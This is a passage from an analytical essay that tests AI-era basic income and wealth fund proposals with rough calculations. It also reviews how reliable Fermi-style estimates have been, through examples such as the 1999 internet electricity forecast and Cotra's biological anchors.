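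In June 2026 he proposed financing a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). The federal capital gains tax raises roughly $250 billion a year, so doubling it would pay for about 8 percent of the program even if investors did not sell less in response (own calculation). Taxes on companies could raise more, but the program would still need most of today's corporate profits.

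### Altman's American Equity Fund

"Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021) is the most detailed proposal from an AI executive. It proposes a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large companies, payable in new shares, and on the value of private land, payable in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds, and within ten years each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year.

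Working backwards, those payments total $3.4 trillion. At 2.5 percent, that requires a tax base of $135 trillion. Altman started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15 percent because the tax would make the assets less attractive:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 = $136 trillion.

The arithmetic is correct, and the growth assumption has been fairly accurate so far. US companies are now worth roughly $75 trillion, and private land perhaps $40 trillion. After applying Altman's 15 percent reduction, the tax would already provide about $9,000 a year to each of 270 million adults (own calculation).

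The assumption that the tax lowers values by only 15 percent is weak. Suppose investors accept shares that pay out 4 percent of their price each year. If the tax then takes 2.5 percent of the value every year, they will want 6.5 percent before tax. With the same payout, the price must fall by 38 percent (1 − 4 ÷ 6.5). A drop of 15 percent would require shares that pay out 14 percent a year. With the larger drop, Altman's payment shrinks to about $9,800, and values would have to rise to 2.7 times their 2021 level, rather than double, to restore it (own calculation).

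The 2.5 percent tax would also be heavy, because on companies worth $75 trillion it comes to $1.9 trillion a year, nearly half of corporate profits. Companies would pay in new shares instead of cash, which would shrink existing owners' stakes. After ten years the new shares would make up 22 percent of each company, and after 28 years half (own calculation). Altman himself warned that the tax must stay well below companies' average growth rate, and that it would encourage them to hand money to shareholders instead of investing it.

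Altman proposed phasing in the tax, with the full rate applying only once GDP had grown 50 percent from the day the law passed. That would take about 20 years at 2 percent growth and a little over four at 10 percent (own calculation). If AI turned out to be less productive than he expects, the full rate would take effect later.

### Nayebi's capability threshold

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2025) estimates how productive AI must become before its profits could pay for a basic income. Nayebi sets the cost at 11 percent of GDP, enough to pay each adult $1,000 a month in 2024. In the model, machines can do 42 percent of tasks, and operating costs use up 60 percent of AI's capital income. The government collects 14.5 percent of the rest, an estimate of the effective federal corporate tax rate. Nayebi finds that AI would have to be about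 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it does. If the government collected a third instead, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times.

A check against the income identity shows a problem. The government gets 14.5 percent of 40 percent, or 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income. To collect 11 percent of GDP, it needs AI income equal to

0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.40) = 1.9 times GDP.

But AI income is part of GDP and cannot exceed it. At the current tax rate, such a tax could raise at most 5.8 percent of GDP, however capable AI becomes. The formula gives a finite threshold because it does not require the shares of income to add up to 100 percent.

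| Tax rate used for the calculation | Share collected | Published threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9 percent | 7.7 times | 306 percent |
| United States | 14.5 percent | 5.6 times | 190 percent |
| Singapore | 17 percent | 5.0 times | 162 percent |
| Norway | 22 percent | 4.2 times | 125 percent |
| Japan | 29.7 percent | 3.5 times | 93 percent |
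| One-third benchmark | 33 percent | 3.2 times | 83 percent |

(The last column is own calculation.)

Only the last two rows are possible, and they require AI's owners to receive more than four fifths of all income in the country. The 60 percent deduction for operating costs makes the test too strict, because what AI companies spend on electricity and staff is income to others that the government can also tax. Without that deduction, AI income would have to be 76 percent of GDP at the US rate and 33 percent at the one-third rate (own calculation).

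The check strengthens Nayebi's qualitative conclusion that how much the government collects matters as much as how capable AI becomes. Capital's share of income cannot exceed 100 percent, so beyond a certain point better AI cannot make up for a low tax rate.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk promises more than a basic income. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, reports that in a mid-April 2026 post on X, Musk called "universal high income," paid by federal checks, the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. In July he told The Economist that the Treasury should "issue people checks." Barrington notes that Musk named no amount, funding or timetable.

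Any test must therefore assume an amount. Paying every adult $100,000 a year would cost $27 trillion, or 82 percent of today's GDP. For the payments to cost only a tenth of GDP, the economy would have to be 8.2 times its present size. Musk expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). To reach that size, the economy would have to grow 11 percent a year for 20 years or 23 percent a year for ten. If the government spent 30 percent of GDP on the payments, growth of 5 percent a year for 20 years or 11 percent a year for ten would be enough (own calculation). So universal high income is possible if one of the faster growth forecasts comes true and voters accept very high taxes.

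In *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, Mullick (2026) reports Musk's argument that AI and robots will raise output so much that the payments need not cause inflation. Musk does not mention taxes. Colliander writes that economists reject the plan.

Musk's argument leaves out the income side of the identity. When robots make an extra $1 trillion of goods, their owners receive an extra $1 trillion of income, which is enough to buy the goods. If the government also sends out $1 trillion in checks without taxing or borrowing to pay for them, a second set of buyers competes for the same goods, and prices rise. Prices stay stable only if the owners leave their income unspent and nobody borrows it to invest. The argument thus assumes the shortage of demand that worries critics of the joint claim. That shortage is unlikely in the extreme scenario, where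 companies want to invest many trillions of dollars a year. Consumer prices were still rising 3.4 percent a year in September, according to Barrington, so the abundance had not yet arrived.

Musk's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk predicted at a White House event in September that AI would increase demand for human labor. If it does, wages will not need to be replaced, though he may have meant the years before work becomes optional.

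### Public wealth funds

Knight reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and now prefers to give citizens a stake in AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that AI companies would start by donating shares. According to Fortune (2026), some industry sources expect a stake of 1 to 5 percent. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would instead require 50 percent.

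Neither stake would come close to replacing wages at present values. Suppose the companies are worth $4 trillion in total, about four times Anthropic's valuation in May, and the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year. A 5 percent stake would pay each adult $30 a year, and the 50 percent stake about $300. At the same payout rate, a fund that paid every adult $12,000 a year would need $81 trillion, more than all US companies are worth (own calculation).

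That is $300,000 per adult, which is a large sum, but Norway has saved roughly $350,000 per citizen from its oil revenue over three decades. However, Norway started with a resource that the state already controlled, while a US fund would have to take shares from current owners or wait for a small stake to grow.

Growth is the main argument for owning shares. A payment fixed at $12,000 would shrink from 9.8 percent of GDP to 3.8 percent after ten years of 10 percent growth (own calculation), while a share of profits would grow with the economy. Growiec and colleagues conclude that once machines can do every essential task, only policies that spread capital or its income widely will reduce inequality for long. These include a basic income, provided the government links it to capital income and pays for it with capital taxes.

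*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the proposals by how much control they give citizens. A basic income lasts only as long as governments choose to pay it, and workers who are no longer needed cannot strike. A state fund can vote as a shareholder, and individual accounts give each citizen a vote. Trammell and Ho add that rich countries already support many retired and disabled people whose labor has little market value, so the political risk may be smaller than it seems.

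### Falling prices

Altman expected $13,500 to buy much more in 2031 than in 2021, because AI would make goods cheaper. But consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since he wrote, so $13,500 now buys what roughly $10,700 bought then (own calculation).

His slogan describes a world where the price of everything halves every two years for decades. If dollar incomes stay the same, people can buy 41 percent more each year and 32 times as much after ten years (own calculation). That rate is faster than explosive growth. The gain is the same as growth in real GDP, so including both a larger real economy and cheaper goods in a forecast counts the benefit twice.

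Cheaper goods would help poor households less than the average suggests, because some things stay scarce. If half of a family's budget goes to rent and AI makes everything else free, its income goes at most twice as far. Altman noted that housing, health care and college had become more expensive while televisions got cheaper, and that redistribution would fail if this continued. His tax on land would partly address this by lowering land prices.

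### Companies that move and countries that import AI

High taxes give companies a reason to leave. Nayebi points out that AI profits are especially mobile because a company can move them between countries through royalties, cloud contracts and the location of its patents. If half of the taxable income moved abroad, the rate needed in the extreme scenario would double from 42 to 84 percent (own calculation). To address this, Altman proposed taxing companies according to how much of their revenue comes from the United States, wherever they are based. Trammell and Ho note that owning shares avoids part of the problem, because dividends reach shareholders wherever a company moves. Seizing half of a company's shares would still encourage founders to start the next one elsewhere.

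Foreign ownership can help or hurt a country that tries to replace wages with AI income. Foreigners hold roughly a fifth of US shares, so they would bear part of Altman's tax while only Americans received the payments. In a country that imports its AI, the income from it goes to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues observe that, for the people living there, this has the same effect on inequality as AI that owned itself and kept its earnings.

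An importing country can tax AI sales, but this would raise little. If it spends 5 percent of GDP on foreign AI, half of that is profit, and it collects half of the profit in tax, it raises 1.25 percent of GDP. That is an eighth of the cost of the American payment, relative to GDP. The larger tax base would be the savings that remain at home. When a company replaces $100 of wages with $20 of imported AI, the other $80 goes to local owners or customers, and the government can tax it like any other income. An importing country therefore does badly mainly if AI companies can charge nearly as much as the workers they replace.

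None of the American proposals would cover people abroad. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would cost $70 trillion a year, or 58 percent of world output. If the world spent the same share of its output on payments as the United States would need to pay each adult $1,000 a month, each adult worldwide would receive about $170 a month (own calculation).

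## How reliable rough checks have been

Almost every check so far has multiplied a few numbers, some of them guesses. Published examples are a poor guide to how well this works, because people tend to publish the estimates that came out well. Luke Muehlhauser suspects that people adjusted the estimates in many textbook examples after looking up the answer. So for *Fermi Estimates* he made four estimates before checking any of them, and reported them all. Besides car sales, he estimated that 6,000 people had died in passenger-jet crashes over 20 years (the actual figure was about 14,600), that New York State spent $50 billion a year on its schools ($53 billion), and that a music website had recorded 250,000 plays of a certain song (2 million). The largest error in his final answers was a factor of eight.

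The schools estimate was close partly by luck. Muehlhauser multiplied 5 million pupils by $10,000 each. The state's public schools had about 2.7 million pupils and spent nearly $20,000 on each, so his two errors, each almost a factor of two, cancelled out.

### How errors combine

If *k* factors are each uncertain by a factor of *f*, their product is uncertain by about f^√k, provided the errors are independent. Errors are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the others. The rule holds because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the squares of the uncertainties in those logarithms add.

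Most real cases fall between fully independent errors and errors that all go the same way. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always move together), the exponent becomes √(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between the errors | Uncertainty of a product of five factors, each within a factor of two |
|---|---|
| 0 | a factor of 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 32 |

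(Own calculations.)

Even a weak correlation between errors in the inputs nearly doubles the uncertainty. Errors are correlated when one optimist or pessimist chooses every input, or when the inputs share a cause. In Acemoglu's chain, for example, if AI turned out better than he expected, the share of work exposed to it, the share that firms hand over and the time saved would all rise.

The same arithmetic shows which input deserves the most work. Suppose four factors are known to within a factor of two and the fifth only to within a factor of ten. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 15. Knowing the first four exactly would reduce that only to a factor of 10, while narrowing the fifth to within a factor of two would reduce it to 4.7 (own calculation).

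### A product of best guesses

Using one best guess for each factor can also hide how wide the range of possible answers is. The standard example is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets where life begins. Many published versions give a large number, yet astronomers have found no other civilizations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

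*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to explain why we might see no other civilizations. In the example, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of the runs.

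The average of 100 is correct, but it describes a typical run poorly. One or two very small factors can make the product tiny, while a few runs with large factors pull up the average. The expected number of civilizations is below 9 in half of the runs and below 1 in a quarter. The formula for combining errors gives a similar picture. With nine factors, each uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7^√9, or roughly 20 (own calculations).

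Sandberg and colleagues then ran two realistic versions of the calculation. In the first, they drew each factor at random from the values earlier researchers had published, and found a 30 percent chance of less than one civilization in the galaxy. In the second, they used ranges based on their own reading of the science, and the chance was 52 percent. The average number of civilizations there was 27 million but the median was 0.32, so reporting only the average would be badly misleading.

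The 52 percent depends heavily on the paper's range for how easily life begins, which has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Any estimate that starts from a range that wide will give a good chance of an empty galaxy. The 30 percent figure, which draws on published guesses, is less open to this objection, but those guesses are not independent and may share the same errors.

Economic inputs are rarely this uncertain. In a chain of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of two, the mean product is about 2.6 times the median (own calculation). That gap is too small to matter when checking for tenfold errors. It does matter when estimating the probability of an extreme outcome, such as explosive growth, because that probability depends on the edges of the range, and a single best guess contains no information about them.

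### Experiments on breaking up estimates

Fermi's method assumes that people can guess the parts of a problem better than the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested this in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* with 151 students at the Wharton business school. The researchers asked up to five questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what share of people smoked and how many cigarettes make a pound, and the researchers combined their answers. They scored each result by how many times too high or too low it was, so 2 and 50 are equally bad answers if the truth is 10.

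The students who got the smaller questions did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. The smaller questions helped most where students knew least. On tobacco, 64 percent of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the answers built from parts. Errors on the hardest question stayed large even when it was split. It asked how many postcards Philadelphia high school students had sent in for a radio contest, and the answer was 66.5 million. The typical direct answer was off by a factor of 350 in one group and 830 in another, and the typical answer from parts was off by factors of 185 and 148.

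Two of the researchers and a colleague, none of whom knew the answers, broke the problems into parts for these students. In a small side test, 11 students who broke up two problems themselves did worse than 11 who were given a ready-made breakdown, though the difference could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a problem can also make estimates less accurate. They put ten questions to 280 people.

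| Question | Correct answer | Typical error, direct guess | Typical error, built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 times | 1.9 times |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
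| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts improved estimates on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or more, and the gain was statistically clear on three. It made estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain on the large questions, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the two ratios gives a typical gain of about fourfold (own calculation).

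Splitting up the question about Argentine immigrants went wrong because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. Participants had to start from the US population, and their typical guess of it was off by a factor of two. MacGregor and Armstrong advise splitting a problem only when the answer is both very large and very uncertain and people are surer of the parts than of the total.

Splitting an estimate into parts also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. People who worked from parts expected 33 percent to be that close, but only 9 percent were.

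Economic claims about AI only partly meet these conditions. The numbers are very large, and anyone can look up GDP or electricity use. But nobody has a good sense of how many tasks firms will automate by 2035, so a forecaster who splits a growth forecast into such factors may do no better than one who guesses the growth rate directly.

MacGregor and Armstrong also mention a misprint that researchers could have caught by checking it against a known total. The 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and others repeated it without question. The Philadelphia area had roughly 350,000 high school students, so each would have written about 190,000 cards, which would take 22 days without sleep at ten seconds a card. The correct figure works out to 190 cards each (own calculation).

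In 2021 Ashwin Kalyan and colleagues found that language models trained specifically on Fermi problems were off by two orders of magnitude on average. Models have improved a lot since then. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take predicted the actual times nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did. But economists now also ask models questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which tasks machines already did in 1950.

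### The effect of wording

Some inputs are opinions that can depend strongly on how the question is asked. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Its research director described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

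The public's median answer was 5 percent, between the superforecasters' 1 percent and the experts' 6 percent. The researchers then showed the same people a list of about ten unlikely events with their odds, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. This time, participants had to give the risk as "1 in X." The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. The drop for all causes is a factor of

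0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000,

a figure that *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites as a warning about surveys on AI. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5 percent risk is an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a risk of 1 in 15 million is an expected loss of about 530 (own calculation). A government that weighs costs against benefits would act very differently on the two answers.

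Neither answer is clearly the true opinion. A percentage scale steers people toward whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of rare events steers them toward long odds. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several participants picked the lowest odds still on it. Karger thinks these people may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. He cites Lina Khan as an example of the same confusion in the other direction. While chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at 15 percent.

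At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. These groups are more used to probabilities, so their answers may move less, but nobody knew by how much.

Wording probably affects the economic inputs in this field less, since most are shares between 1 and 99 percent. But a choice of threshold, such as the number of conversations Anthropic required before it counted a task, can cause similar errors.

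### The electricity use of the internet in 1999

The clearest case with a known outcome also concerns electricity for computing. In May 1999 the writer Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills published an article in Forbes titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming." They wrote that a lump of coal burned somewhere in America every time somebody ordered a book online, at a rate of about a pound of coal for every 2 megabytes of data (copy in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, Mills and Lovins, 1999). In a longer report the same month, Mills estimated that the internet used about 8 percent of US electricity and all computing 13 percent. He and Huber expected computing to need half of the country's electricity within a decade.

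Mills reached his total by listing types of equipment and multiplying the number of units of each by their power draw and hours of use. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, at the request of an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, compared these inputs with measurements and cut the total by about a factor of eight (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999, *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*).

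| Equipment | Mills, terawatt-hours a year | Koomey and colleagues | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 13 times |
| Servers for other web sites | 52 | 2.1 | 25 times |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | 9 times |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 6 times |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 6 times |
| Routers and the manufacture of equipment | 53 | about 12 | 4 times |
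| Total | 295 | about 37 | 8 times |

(The last two figures in the third column and the last column are own calculations, based on the published factor of eight for the total.)

Mills' largest single error was overestimating the power a mainframe uses. He assumed 250 kilowatts, half of it for cooling. The other 125 kilowatts was close to what Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer drew, one of the most powerful machines in the world. Koomey and colleagues started from a typical IBM mainframe, allowed generously for extra equipment and cooling, and got 19 kilowatts. Correcting this alone removes only 22 percent of the total, so Mills' conclusion would have held if this had been his only error.

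Mills's estimate for servers had the largest proportional error. He took the number of servers from an article that counted 5 million web sites, and treated each American site as a separate computer, though one server can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per server and cut the assumed power per server from 1.5 kilowatts to 0.3. For PCs, Mills assumed one kilowatt, but a measured PC drew about 40 watts and its monitor about 90.

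This total is a sum, and errors in a long sum tend to cancel even better than errors in a product if some are overestimates and others are underestimates. The errors in the table don't cancel because they are all overestimates.

At a US House committee hearing in February 2000, Mills defended his method as a way to get a "reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate" without a detailed inventory. He compared it to estimating the size of a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks sold. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, replied that a ballpark estimate is only as good as its assumptions. By then his group had completed a full inventory of office, telephone and network equipment. Including the energy used to make it, this equipment used about 3 percent of US electricity, compared with Mills' estimate of 13 percent.

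Working backwards from the claim would have raised doubts even without measurements of any equipment. For computing to grow from 13 percent to half of all electricity use in ten years while other uses stayed the same, total use would have had to grow 5.7 percent a year (own calculation). Actual use had grown 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and only 2.1 percent a year since then, although the internet was spreading fast. At 2.1 percent growth, all other uses would have had to shrink by 29 percent over the decade for computing to reach half (own calculation).

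The figure spread anyway. Interactive Week reported that George W. Bush cited the 8 percent figure in a Michigan campaign speech on energy policy, and that investment banks and natural gas companies had put it in their reports. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, an article in American Scientist, traced every source it followed back to Huber and Mills.

In a 2026 presentation, NASEO, an association of state energy officials, compared the Forbes forecast with what happened. Data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity in 2010, but the forecast was that the whole digital economy would use half by then. Even the 2026 Berkeley Lab report puts data centers' share at 11.8 percent in 2030, three decades after the article.

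In their 1999 memo, Koomey and colleagues were right about the level of electricity use but deliberately made no forecast. Anyone who concluded from it that computing would always be a minor user of electricity would have made the opposite mistake to Mills, because even an accurate check on today's total does not show how fast it will grow.

### Biological anchors

A rough estimate can also influence strategy before anyone knows whether it is right. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Open Philanthropy funded much of the research on AI safety, and the forecast became a common starting point for arguments about how soon to prepare.

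Cotra measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and estimated four quantities:

- how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020;
- how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, which she expected to halve every two to three years;
- how fast computing would get cheaper, with the price halving about every two and a half years;
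- how much somebody would spend on one training run, which she put at $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when the largest budget buys enough computing.

The first quantity is the hardest, and Cotra used biology to estimate it. Her lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 FLOP if it performs about 10^15 FLOP a second for about a billion seconds (32 years). Her highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Four more anchors, based on the size of the genome and on brain-sized neural networks, lie between these. She weighted the anchors by judgment, kept 10 percent for the possibility that none was high enough, and got a median date for transformative AI of about 2050. In August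 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough and would need less training.

The two extreme anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra could still get a usable date because her other three quantities all change exponentially, which makes the date look far more certain than the computing requirement behind it. At the rates she assumed, the computing that a budget can effectively buy grows about 2.5-fold a year, so each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by 2.6 years, and all 17 delay it by about 43 years (own calculation, ignoring the ceiling on spending).

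Critics focused on that input. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the figure for one is almost no guide to the other, and the requirement could therefore be nearly anything. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010, and that people tend to forecast advanced AI about 30 years ahead, as Cotra did. Her defenders answered that she had spread her weights widely to reflect this ignorance, and that planners needed some estimate. The weights were still her own opinion, and different ones would have moved the median by decades.

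As of late 2026, nobody can check the forecast date, because AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and neither 2040 nor 2050 has arrived. But some of the forecast's inputs can now be tested.

Cotra's spending assumption has held up well. It implies $1.4 billion for 2026 (own calculation). Renting a gigawatt of computing costs roughly $10 billion a year, so using all of one of today's largest data centers for three months would cost about $2.5 billion.

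Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held from 2020 to 2026, algorithms improved about 500-fold, compared with 5-fold on her assumption. Changing only this input moves her median from 2050 to about 2035, if progress can stay that fast until then (own calculation). She had expected algorithmic gains to run out sooner.

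Cotra's lowest anchor, the computation in a human lifetime of learning, has failed at its central value. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. That is 20 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy. The higher anchors remain untested, so the critics may yet be right that the biological comparison is not very informative. But the input that has contributed most to making 2050 look late is a growth rate that few of them disputed.

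### When checks work and when they mislead

Checks have worked best when the checker could compare a claim with something someone else had measured for another purpose. Anyone who knew the number of students in Philadelphia could have caught the misprint about postcards, and anyone who knew the growth of US electricity use had reason to doubt Huber and Mills. Koomey and colleagues therefore recommended estimating the electricity used by all office equipment before estimating the internet's share. Analysts know the total number of PCs much better than the number used for the internet, and the parts of a complete inventory have to add up to the total.

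Identities and physical limits are more reliable still, because they require little or no guessing. No measurement could make a tax workable if it requires AI companies to earn 1.9 times GDP. But a claim can satisfy every identity and limit and still be wrong. For example, computing never came to use half of US electricity, though no law of physics prevented it.

A rough check is unreliable when its result depends on one parameter that experts dispute. For example, the gain from automating office work depends so heavily on the elasticity of substitution that better estimates of the other inputs can't settle it. The useful result in such cases is a range and the name of the disputed parameter.

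Inputs that change fast cause a different kind of error, whose size can be estimated in advance. If a quantity changes by a factor of *r* each year, a figure that is *t* years old is off by a factor of r^t. The IEA estimates that the energy AI uses per task falls at least tenfold a year, so a figure from six months ago is more than three times too high (own calculation). The labor share moves by only about a percentage point a year, so last year's figure is fine for almost any rough check.

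Comparing a stock with a flow, or a maximum with an average, usually gives an error of a known size, so one division corrects it once somebody notices. Readers who took Cahn's lifetime total for a yearly target were off by a factor of about five, the life of the equipment in years. Koomey and colleagues found that electronic equipment typically draws a third to a half of the power on its label, so an estimate based on labels is two to three times too high.

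Assumptions chosen to reach a verdict are harder to notice, because each one can look reasonable. If an author overstates each of five inputs by 50 percent, their product is too high by a factor of 1.5^5, or 7.6 (own calculation), about as large as Mills' error. Koomey pointed out that an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association sponsored Mills' report, and that Mills used the result to argue against limits on coal. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a number wrong, but it is a reason to check which conclusion the errors favor. The best protection is to redo the calculation with inputs that an opponent would choose and see whether the conclusion still holds.
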